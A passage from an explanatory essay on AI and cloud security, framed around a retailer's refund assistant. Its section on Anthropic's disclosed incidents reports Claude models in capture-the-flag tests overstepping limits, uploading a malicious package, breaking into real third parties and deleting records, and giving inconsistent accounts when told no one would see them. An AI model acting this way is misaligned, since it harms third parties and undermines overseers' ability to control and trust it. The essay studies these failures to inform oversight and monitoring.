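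Qi and colleagues add that security is often a precondition for safety. A fraud detector that treats customers equally may stop doing so if someone tampers with its training data. But security does not guarantee safety, because a detector that nobody has tampered with can still treat new customers badly.

Harm from misalignment is the hardest to classify by cause. No person intends it, but the model may take a long series of steps that seem deliberate and look like an intrusion to the victim.

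### Claude's intrusions during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the models' conduct. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

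All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its products.

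| Model | What it did | What its reasoning said about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly, that they were simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated third parties | That it was using a copy of the whole internet, until it recognised its mistake and stopped |
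| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | That the company was real but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

The open connection was a familiar kind of mistake, so its source was accidental in the guide's terms. Any competent security team would know to block outgoing connections, test the block before each exercise and write the requirement into the partner's contract. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises as intended.

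A conventional incident review could stop there, and the first one nearly did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to think their targets were part of the simulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a critic's complaint that the company also told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim.

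By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and for recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Much of the evidence came from resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the information it had been given and checked whether its actions changed. When they added signs that Mythos 5's environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret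 them as coming from a real system.

The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and none of the prompts listed which systems they were allowed to attack. Being misinformed may partly explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. It probably explains little about Mythos 5. The internal research model is an intermediate case. It stopped as soon as it recognised that its targets were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

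In another incident, the model's conduct is easier to separate from the configuration of its test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Nobody had misconfigured the connection, so fixing a configuration error could not have prevented those actions.

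In these incidents, the models pursued their assigned goals by unacceptable means. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

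Fixing a model's behavior is slower and less certain than closing a connection. The researchers searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

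The retailer cannot isolate the support assistant as Anthropic's partner should have isolated the exercises, so it matters how the model uses whatever access it still has.

### Models as insider risks

Security teams have experience with people who have legitimate access and may misuse it. On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", which proposes treating models the same way. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*, his reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are "necessarily malicious".

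This approach appeals to security teams because they can act without first explaining the model's behaviour. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire* points out that Nadella leaves alignment aside, and adds that companies already know how to manage employees with wide access. They verify identities, limit privileges, log activity and keep systems separate.

NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) sets out Satya Nadella's seven principles. They include records of every meaningful action, which the model cannot tamper with; permissions it cannot extend; and an authorised person who can always stop it mid-task. Nadella also wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a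 model that may recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it. Having conventional code check the refund form before paying already applies this principle.

Microsoft sells AI models and the infrastructure that runs them, so it benefits if customers accept that containment is largely their job. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but the advice is sensible regardless of who gives it. The proposal resembles the earlier suggestion to list the model as a threat actor, but it doesn't imply hostile intent.

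The comparison with an employee breaks down in several places. Companies influence employees partly through consequences, such as dismissal or prosecution, and partly by vetting them before they start. Companies also learn from experience whom to trust. A clerk who has handled refunds honestly for five years will probably do so next week. But the assistant's good record may end on the day its provider updates the model, because an update is more like replacing the clerk with someone else of the same name.

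Copies of a model also share their faults. Suppose a clerk who reviews refund requests misses 5% of the improper ones. If a second clerk makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% get past both. If two copies of one model do the reviewing and they err on the same requests, 5% still get through, and the second review catches nothing new. Nadella therefore recommends that a different model or an independent mechanism verify important actions. NDTV Profit notes that this reduces shared blind spots but can't eliminate them.

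Questioning a model after an incident is less informative than it looks. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them. Employees also give self-serving accounts, but investigators can rerun a model from the moment before a bad decision, with one fact changed, to see what it does, which they can't do with an employee. A security team that treats the model purely as an insider may question it and neglect this better experiment.

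The insider comparison is also of little use for harm a model causes while acting within its authority. A clerk who quotes the wrong return period needs better training, and one who follows a rule that disadvantages newcomers is obeying the company, so nobody would call either an insider threat. Nadella's principle of continuous testing could catch such failures only if someone decides to test for them. Treating models as insiders therefore helps most with the skipped carrier check and least with the fraud detector's error rates.

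### What an outside reviewer can establish

If a model's conduct matters, a company would like an independent expert to vouch for it. METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims shows how much such an expert can offer now.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's argument rests on three main claims: that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious damage unnoticed, that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

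In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

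A customer who reads only that a model's risk is "low" won't know why it is considered safe, and the reason matters for judging later models. If the model reliably avoids harmful actions, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, the reassurance weakens with each new model.

The terms of the review limited it as well. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence they receive, but not whether that evidence is complete. Access to more evidence affected this review, since examples found only in the internal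 version made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

More access would help with this. In October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. Some were enthusiastic, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He compared them to two auditors in a large computer network, who find real problems in the places they have time to reach.

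Even with access, evaluators can only test situations somebody thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Repeating its existing tests would not have shown how a model behaves in one. In an earlier review, of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but warned that tests may be less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic has since made a similar point. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model).

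Security auditors also sample and miss things, but when they find an open connection, they can usually say how to close it and then confirm that it is closed. A reviewer of a model's conduct can show that a fault exists with one transcript, but nobody yet has a test that would show the fault is absent.

The retailer will know less about its rented model than METR knew about Anthropic's. It can ask the provider whether outside reviewers were free to publish their findings, and whether the tests included a case like a customer service agent whose tools stop working halfway through a task. Good answers would help, but they would not justify raising the $2,000 daily limit on automatic refunds to more than the retailer could afford to lose.

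## Cloud security practices that carry over

Even if the support assistant's model works perfectly, a fraudster may be able to take addresses or money by breaking into another part of the system. The assistant's software runs on computers that the retailer rents from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing and storage over the internet. The software also contains code written by outside developers and holds the keys to a payment service.

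Some security specialists argue that AI infrastructure is cloud infrastructure with different hardware, and that companies should protect it with the practices they already use.

### The argument that AI is cloud

In *AI is still a workload*, Villanueva (2026) compares each common use of AI with a more familiar workload, meaning any program or job that runs on rented computers. He likens using a chatbot at work to using any other online software, building a chatbot on someone else's model to calling an outside service, and training your own model to running one more large program. He concludes that the same best practices apply, though companies must also allow for the unpredictability of language models.

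Villanueva works for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, but Lai and Spring make a similar case in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote it for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which has no product to sell. Spring also led the study of whether machine learning flaws should get CVE identifiers. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can either craft a deceptive input or break into the server that runs the model. Attackers already know how to break into servers, so protections specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure.

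Lai and Spring's argument is about what to do first. They accept that some problems, such as adversarial examples, remain after a company has applied all the ordinary security practices.

*Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online book on AI security, matches the parts of an AI system with older equivalents. The servers that run a model correspond to web servers, and a store of models corresponds to a store of software packages. The chapter says that the special processors used for AI don't change the threat model, and that most AI security incidents are infrastructure incidents. The match between components is convincing, but only evidence about incidents could establish where most of the harm comes from.

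Palo Alto Networks, another security company, surveyed 2,800 executives and security staff and concluded that the attack surface "hasn't moved far" from cloud infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI security is fundamentally a cloud infrastructure problem, says Palo Alto Networks* (2025). A month later, the company's *Is AI a New Challenge for Cloud Security?* (2026) answered "yes and no", arguing that existing monitoring lacks controls that models need, such as checks for poisoned training data and continuous evaluation of outputs.

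### Identities and permissions for programs

Programs in the cloud log in much as people do. A company creates a separate identity for each program and lists the actions the program may take, and the cloud provider blocks any others. The program receives a token that proves its identity for a limited time, and other services check the token before they respond.

The retailer should give the assistant its own identity, separate from the website's. Someone who hijacks the website then can't use the website's identity to issue refunds, and the security team can switch off the assistant without taking the website down. *Infrastructure* recommends that every program start with no permissions, because companies that plan to reduce broad access later rarely do. It also suggests a different identity for each version of a model. If refunds jumped after an update, the retailer could then see which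 version had requested them.

Many companies have not finished this work. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found AI identities with excessive privileges in 18% of organisations, though Tenable has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools to detect it.

An identity shows that a request to the order database came from the assistant, but not which customer the request is for, so the retailer's software still has to verify the customer. Permissions also don't take into account the reason for an action, so an assistant with permission to refund up to $50 can refund $30 whether or not the customer is owed it.

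### Network segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. A company that trains its own models might put training, customer-facing models and stored data in separate zones. The retailer rents its model, so it needs a simpler setup in which the assistant's software can reach only the mailbox, the order lookup, the payment service and the model provider.

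Malicious code in the assistant's software can't send stolen data to a network address that isn't on the approved list. But the assistant also has to email strangers, so if a hidden instruction makes the model put a customer's address in a reply, the data leaves through a connection that the rules allow.

### Secrets management

Secrets are passwords, keys and tokens. A secrets manager stores them in one place, gives each one to the programs allowed to use it, and helps the company replace them regularly. Without one, programmers tend to leave secrets in code, where anyone who can read the code can copy them.

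The assistant needs one key for the model provider and another for the payment service. A thief can make money from the model key without touching any orders. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* (2026) reports that criminals resell stolen access to AI models at a discount, and that some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed. A spending limit on the key would cap the loss, much as the daily limit does for refunds.

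A secrets manager controls who can fetch a key but not where the key goes next. If a programmer pastes a payment key into the system prompt, the model might repeat it to a customer. The model doesn't need the key, because it can request a refund and conventional code can add the key when contacting the payment service.

### Verified software supply chains

Most programs rely on packages, pieces of code that other people publish, and those packages usually rely on more packages. A company can check this supply chain in four steps:

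1. List every package and its version. Such a list is a software bill of materials.
2. Pin each package, which means always installing one exact file. The build system identifies the file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.
3. Check the publisher's digital signature.
4. Wait a few days before installing a new version, so that other people have time to find anything malicious.

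The same steps apply to the packages the assistant uses to read emails and contact the model provider. Lai and Spring want models and their training data on the list too. This matters because companies don't always know which models they have. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) found that 68% of the organisations that run models themselves received them through other companies' software. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, drew on data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments and described its figures as lower bounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026).

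The checks show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that it is harmless. A programmer can read the code of an ordinary package to find out, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, so a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would pass every check. A retailer that rents a model over the internet never receives a file to check.

### Logs

Cloud providers offer audit services that record who has done what with a company's data and models, according to TechTarget. An entry for the assistant might show that its identity refunded $30 on order 1042 at 9:14. The security team can use such entries to total the day's refunds or raise an alarm when many go to accounts opened that week.

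The entry would look the same whether the customer was owed the money or a hidden instruction had manipulated the model. To investigate, the team also needs the email and the model's version, output and full input. Even with these records, the team can't identify the cause of a refund until somebody reruns the case without the suspicious sentence, much as Anthropic's researchers reran their models after the intrusions.

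*Infrastructure* recommends keeping audit logs outside the control of the system they describe, in storage where people and programs can add entries but not change or delete them. Detailed logs are also dangerous to keep because they contain whatever customers wrote, so the retailer should restrict access to them and delete them after a set period.

### Configuration checks

A cloud account can have thousands of settings, and one wrong setting can expose a database to the public. Companies use automated tools to check the settings against rules, such as a ban on databases that accept internet connections without a password. The retailer could run such a tool every day on the order database and the stored emails.

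The tool can also confirm that conventional code still contains the $50 refund threshold, if someone writes a rule for it. It can confirm that an instruction is in the system prompt, but not that the model will follow it.

### Shared responsibility

When a company moves to the cloud, its provider takes over some security duties and the company keeps the rest. This division, called shared responsibility, depends on what the company rents. It might rent bare servers and install a model on them, use a managed machine learning platform where the provider also runs the software for training and operating models, or send text to a hosted model and receive the output, as the retailer does. *Infrastructure* and Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* support roughly this division.

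| Duty | Rented servers | Managed machine learning platform | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Mostly the provider | Provider |
| Protect the model's parameters | Customer | Customer, with the provider's tools | Provider |
| Decide who may use the model | Customer | Customer | Customer |
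| Decide what data to send to it | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Check its output before acting on it | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Make it behave as the customer intends | Neither can do this alone | Neither can do this alone | Neither can do this alone |

Customers often mistakenly assume that the provider does more than it has agreed to. For example, a provider can't know which of the retailer's files are confidential, so it can't decide who should see them.

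The model's developer may be a third party. Oracle points out that the company that owns the servers often did not develop the model. If the retailer ran a downloaded model on rented servers, the server company would generally not be responsible for the model's flaws.

A provider that has to update an operating system can finish the job and show that it has done so, but no one can do that for the assistant's behaviour, the last row of the table. The retailer knows its refund policy and writes the system prompt but can't change the model's parameters, while the model's developer can retrain the model but has never seen the refund policy. Oracle does divide some duties that affect behaviour. For finished AI software, it makes the vendor responsible for default safety filters and the customer responsible for policy on what data to enter, but these duties only oblige each party to try to get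 the behaviour right.

If a retailer's AI assistant invents a 60-day return period, the model's developer could blame an unclear prompt, while the retailer could blame the model for not following it. Both might be right. A contract can settle which of them pays, but it can't prevent the next mistake. If the retailer trained its own model, it would control both the policy and the parameters, but it still couldn't guarantee what the model would do.

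*Securing AI*, a Google Cloud paper by Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones, recommends a written chart of who is responsible for what. They expect the team that developed a model to handle risks such as bias. If the model is rented, that team works for another company, so the retailer would have to name one of its own staff. That person should be able to test the assistant's replies, rewrite the prompt, lower the refund limit and switch the assistant off.

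### Conventional incidents in AI systems

Several AI companies have suffered incidents that ordinary cloud practices could have prevented.

Wiz's *AI Security 101* describes a case, made public in 2023, in which a misconfigured SAS token exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private data, including AI training files and credentials. A SAS token is a signed addition to a web address that lets anyone with the address access files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Its creator chooses which files it covers and when it expires. This token covered far more than it should have, which was a failure of least privilege regardless of what the files contained.

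In January 2025, Wiz researcher Gal Nagli looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model had just become famous, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error*. Wiz listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, tried ports beyond the usual two, and within minutes reached a database that required no password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and accepted any command. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. A routine configuration check could have found the exposed database.

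The attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 were more elaborate. LiteLLM is a free package that connects applications to AI models, so a company like the retailer might well use it. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer explain how they think the March attack worked:

1. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version.
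2. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the build system installed the malicious version.
3. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived publishing passwords, so the scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used the passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched users' computers for more credentials.

Pinning, segmentation and secrets management each address one of these weaknesses. The malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed. CloudSEK, the security company that counted them, cautioned that exposure doesn't prove attackers got in. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says users of its official packaged server were not affected, because that version pinned its dependencies.

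LiteLLM then rebuilt its publishing system with isolated environments and stronger checks, but an attacker compromised it again in October. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker apparently held stolen tokens for three engineers' accounts. The attacker used one account to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete records of these actions. Requiring a second person's approval didn't help, because the attacker controlled both the account that made the change and the one that approved the release.

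LiteLLM believes the tokens came from the logs of an internal system that was open to the internet. It had observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes includes a user's access token in a response, so a system that logs responses can end up storing the token. A security team that searches its own code for secrets might not think to search a model's output. The incident was mostly conventional, but an AI system's behaviour may have contributed to it.

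In November, attackers put a credential stealer in two releases of Microsoft's official package for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the stealer copied stored secrets and also requested new identity tokens from cloud services. Nobody has confirmed that it received any. Giving a program its own identity removes the need for a stored password, but malicious code inside the program can still request a token as that program. Replacing stolen passwords doesn't cancel such a token. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises companies to let credentials expire within an hour and to block outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. The stealer sent everything to one public web address, so such a block could have stopped the theft.

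AI-specific protections can be irrelevant to attacks like these. Tensorlake sells software that isolates AI agents so they can't damage anything around them. In October, someone published a malicious version of its developer package. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran during installation, outside the isolated area, on computers that might hold valuable credentials. This supports Lai and Spring's argument that ordinary security should come first.

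Researchers detected the Tensorlake package after about 11 minutes, and October's malicious LiteLLM release stayed in the main Python package store for an hour and 44 minutes. A company that waits a week before installing new versions would have avoided both, as well as the LiteLLM attack in March. The company would also get urgent security fixes a week late unless it made exceptions for them.

Deliberate testing gives a more mixed picture than the incidents. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned by attacking the company's own products. An AI video-processing application had an outdated component with a conventional flaw that let an attacker send requests through the server. Other cases had no conventional equivalent. The team got an image-reading model to produce dangerous content, examined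 how a chatbot answered a user in distress, and tested an image generator for gender bias. The team concluded that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

After the DeepSeek discovery, Wiz wrote that the immediate security risks of AI applications come from the infrastructure and tools around them. The known incidents support this, but infrastructure failures are also more likely to become public. Wiz sells cloud security, and its researchers looked for the kind of weakness they know how to find. Outsiders can see an open database, and nobody disputes that it is a security failure. If a retailer's AI assistant pays a refund it should not have, only the retailer could discover the mistake, because the refund looks like any other.

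Uneven disclosure can distort which AI failures seem most common. Suppose that in one year AI systems suffer 100 infrastructure failures and 100 harmful failures of model behaviour. If 40% of the infrastructure failures become public but only 5% of the behavioural ones do, 45 failures will be public. Of these, 40, or 89%, will be infrastructure failures, although they made up only half of the total.

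*Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*, an article from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, cites a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the report, most knowledge of AI vulnerabilities comes from laboratory tests, and vulnerabilities in deployed systems are not fully understood. Published attacks on deployed models may therefore be scarce because such attacks are rare, or because few companies can recognise them.

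Some infrastructure failures also go unreported. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Brackett (2026) observes that cloud providers don't consistently disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. She thinks secure AI requires a secure cloud, and that the public data on cloud flaws is too poor to set priorities well. So the published record omits some failures of both kinds, and nobody knows the proportions.

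Any count also depends on what qualifies as an AI incident. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the March attack as one because it treats LiteLLM as an AI system. But LiteLLM is conventional software that passes requests to models, and the credential stealer would have worked equally well in a charting package. Anyone who counts such cases as AI incidents will find that most AI incidents are conventional, partly because of how they counted.

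These biases matter less for some conclusions than for others. One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI company can expose its users' chats through an open database, so the retailer should check its own databases. But such cases, however many there are, can't show that the assistant's behaviour is a minor risk.

The retailer can collect better evidence about that itself. Each month, an employee could choose 300 of the assistant's replies at random and compare them with the written policy and the order records. If three were wrong, the error rate would probably be between 0.2% and 2.9%. That range is wide, but it is based on replies to the retailer's own customers and doesn't depend on which failures outsiders notice.

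## How far AI adoption resembles cloud adoption around 2012

Security staff who feel unprepared for AI often hear that they have faced this situation before, with cloud computing around 2012. On this view, companies are adopting AI before they know how to protect it, as they did with the cloud, and security teams will catch up again. If that is right, the retailer's security team can extend its skills to the support assistant much as it once extended them to rented servers.

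The 2012 date is approximate, because sources date the cloud's early years differently. Google's Anton Chuvakin (2025), in *AI Adoption*, puts them in the mid-2010s. Wilson (2024), a former Amazon employee, says in the slides *The Evolution of Cloud Security* that companies experimented with the cloud from 2010 to 2013 and moved into production in 2014 and 2015. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in *Growth of AI Through a Cloud Lens*, counts from 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and servers, and thinks the cloud took about another decade to mature. If AI adoption is counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is now about as old as cloud adoption was in 2010 by Hashimoto's count.

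People draw opposite lessons from the comparison. Hashimoto finds it encouraging, because the early cloud was impractical for most businesses and its gaps closed one by one. Chuvakin uses it to warn that companies are repeating their old mistakes. Both views fit the history, since cloud security did mature, but only after many avoidable breaches.

### What cloud customers could control in 2012

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its cloud storage service to the public in March 2006, according to its *Announcing Amazon S3* (2006). Customers could share files with anyone on the internet from the first day, so they could expose their data by mistake, and AWS added controls against this over the next 17 years.

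| Date | What AWS introduced | What it gave customers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Identity service | A separate login and permissions for each person or program |
| August 2011 | Private networks, after a trial period | A part of the cloud closed off from the public internet |
| June 2012 | Roles for servers | An easier way for programs on a rented server to use other AWS services |
| November 2013 | Audit log | A record of who changed what |
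| February 2017 | Organisation-wide policies | Limits that apply to all of a company's accounts at once |
| April 2023 | Public access blocked on all new storage | Protection for customers who never change the settings |

Histories of the period give dates a year apart for two of these services because AWS released previews first. AWS (2010) announced a trial of the identity service in September 2010, while AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* dates the launch to May 2011. AWS (2016) previewed organisation-wide policies in November 2016, and AWS (2017) made them available to all customers in February 2017. InfoQ (2011) reported the end of the trial period for private networks.

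Before the identity service existed, a company's employees and programs all shared one account that could do anything, according to Wiz's *Twenty Years of Cloud Security Research*. By 2012 the company could give each of them separate permissions. But if it discovered that a folder of customer records was public, it had no way to find out who had made it public or when. On November 13, 2013, AWS announced a log that would record this information (AWS, 2013).

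In 2014 an attacker destroyed Code Spaces, a company that stored other companies' program code, by getting into its single powerful AWS account and deleting some or all of its servers, data and backups. According to Wilson, Code Spaces was out of business within 12 hours. Its backups protected it against a broken disk, but because they were in the same account, anyone with the account's password could delete them.

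A control also does little for customers who don't turn it on. According to Wilson, accidental data exposure peaked between 2015 and 2017, when the identity service and the audit log already existed. The victims included a US intelligence agency and 119,000 FedEx customers. AWS responded by marking public folders on its control screen in 2017, offering a single switch to block public access in 2018 and turning the block on for all new storage in 2023. It also eventually enabled the audit log by default for every customer.

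### The earlier argument about whether anything was new

The current dispute about AI closely resembles an earlier one about the cloud. Schneier (2009), in *Cloud Computing*, called the cloud "nothing new" and compared it with the timesharing of the 1960s, when many users shared one computer, but he made an exception for trust. A company can add protections around a computer in its own building in case the computer's maker can't be trusted, but it has to trust an outside provider completely. Berkeley Clouds' *cloud security* (2009), a blog post by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise found that outside threats to clouds resembled those to any large data centre, but that the provider and the customer now divided responsibility for them.

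Yanpei Chen, Vern Paxson and Randy Katz, also at Berkeley, made the fullest case for continuity in a 2010 technical report. In their abstract, which appears on the blog Jad Reads, they argued that few cloud security issues were "fundamentally new or fundamentally intractable", and that many seemed new only because people had forgotten timesharing. They thought the complications of trust among many parties were new to some degree, as was the resulting need for provider and customer to be able to audit each other.

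One example was an FBI raid on a cloud data centre because one customer might have broken the law. The investigators needed to know that they had seized all the evidence, and the other customers with data in the building needed to know that the investigators had taken nothing else. A company with its own data centre doesn't share it with other customers.

*What CISOs Need to Know about Cloud Computing*, a series that the research firm Securosis began in November 2013, described the cloud as a change to "core security practices" and much more than a kind of outsourcing. It said that some risks grew, some shrank, some were new and some disappeared, but it didn't claim that the cloud was more dangerous.

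In the next part, Securosis' *How the Cloud Is Different for Security* traced the difference to abstraction and automation. Abstraction means that software presents a pool of machines as whatever servers, networks and disks a customer asks for. Automation means that software also creates and removes them, with no administrator involved. These examples show how that changed a security team's work:

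- A rented server might exist for an hour at a busy time, so a weekly scan for vulnerabilities would never see it.
- An attacker with the right credentials could copy an entire data centre and publish it with about ten lines of code.
- Most clouds kept no log of the commands that managed them.
- A security team could check the settings of every server at once with about 20 lines of code, which was nearly impossible with traditional tools.

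Rich Mogull (2014) wrote in *New Paper* that many of his first assumptions about cloud security had been wrong, even though he had worked on little else for some time. CloudPassage had agreed to license the finished paper, but Securosis said the company had no special influence over the contents.

An article on InfoQ took the middle position that the cloud made some well-understood vulnerabilities more significant and added a few new ones. It criticized people in the debate for using "risk", "threat" and "vulnerability" interchangeably and for blaming the cloud for unrelated problems. Both criticisms apply to much current writing about AI.

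### What the Capital One breach settled

In 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen data about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, as Computer Weekly's *Capital One hit with $80m fine by US regulators* reports. The bank ran much of its business on AWS. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* reconstructs the attack roughly as follows:

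1. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website, on one of its rented servers.
2. Through the firewall, the attacker reached the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud server can look up information about itself.
3. The metadata service returned the name of the server's role, and then temporary credentials for that role.
4. The role had permission to read stored files, so the attacker used the credentials to copy them.

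The misconfigured firewall was conventional software, but the metadata service existed only in the cloud. The firewall was a confused deputy, because it used the server's position to fetch something the attacker could not have fetched directly. The server's role came from the feature AWS introduced in June 2012, which simplified the handling of credentials but also created a new place to steal them from.

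The breach supports the Berkeley researchers on what went wrong, because misconfigured software and excessive permissions are old problems. The OCC (2020), which supervises American national banks, fined Capital One $80 million because it had not established effective ways to assess risk before it moved to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies. Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates that move to around 2015. A bank supervisor in the 1980s would also have asked for a risk assessment before such a change.

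The breach also supports Securosis's view of what staff had to know. The cause was familiar, but a security team needed new knowledge to recognise how serious the fault was. A firewall specialist who had never heard of the metadata service and didn't know how roles worked would have seen a moderate fault in one server and missed the route it opened to every file that the role could read.

Chen, Paxson and Katz were also right about trust among many parties. The attacker had worked for Amazon, the cloud provider. Amazon told Krebs on Security that a misconfigured firewall "and not the underlying infrastructure" had caused the intrusion (*What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack*, 2019). Capital One's firewall and Amazon's metadata service had both contributed to the theft, but only Capital One paid the fine.

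This breach suggests that the two sides were answering different questions, though one case can't settle the dispute. The Berkeley report addressed whether the problems were new, while Securosis addressed whether the work was new. Both could be right, because security teams may have to learn new work to handle an old problem. The same is true of much of AI security. Excessive permissions are an old problem, but a team needs to know how prompt injection works to see why an assistant's permission to read every order matters so much when strangers can send the assistant messages.

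### What the comparison gets right

AI adoption most resembles cloud adoption around 2012 in how experiments become production systems. Chuvakin describes developers who rented a few cloud servers to learn on and left them unsecured because they held nothing sensitive. Their managers were impressed and asked them to move the company's real systems to the cloud. The developers copied their existing setup, so the unsecured experiment became the design for everything else.

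The support assistant could easily have started this way. Suppose an employee builds a trial version in an afternoon. To save time, he connects it with his own login, which can read and delete every order. He tries it on 20 emails and it works well, so the company switches it on for all customers the next week. The permission was harmless while he chose the emails himself, but nobody considered whether a program reading strangers' emails should be able to delete orders.

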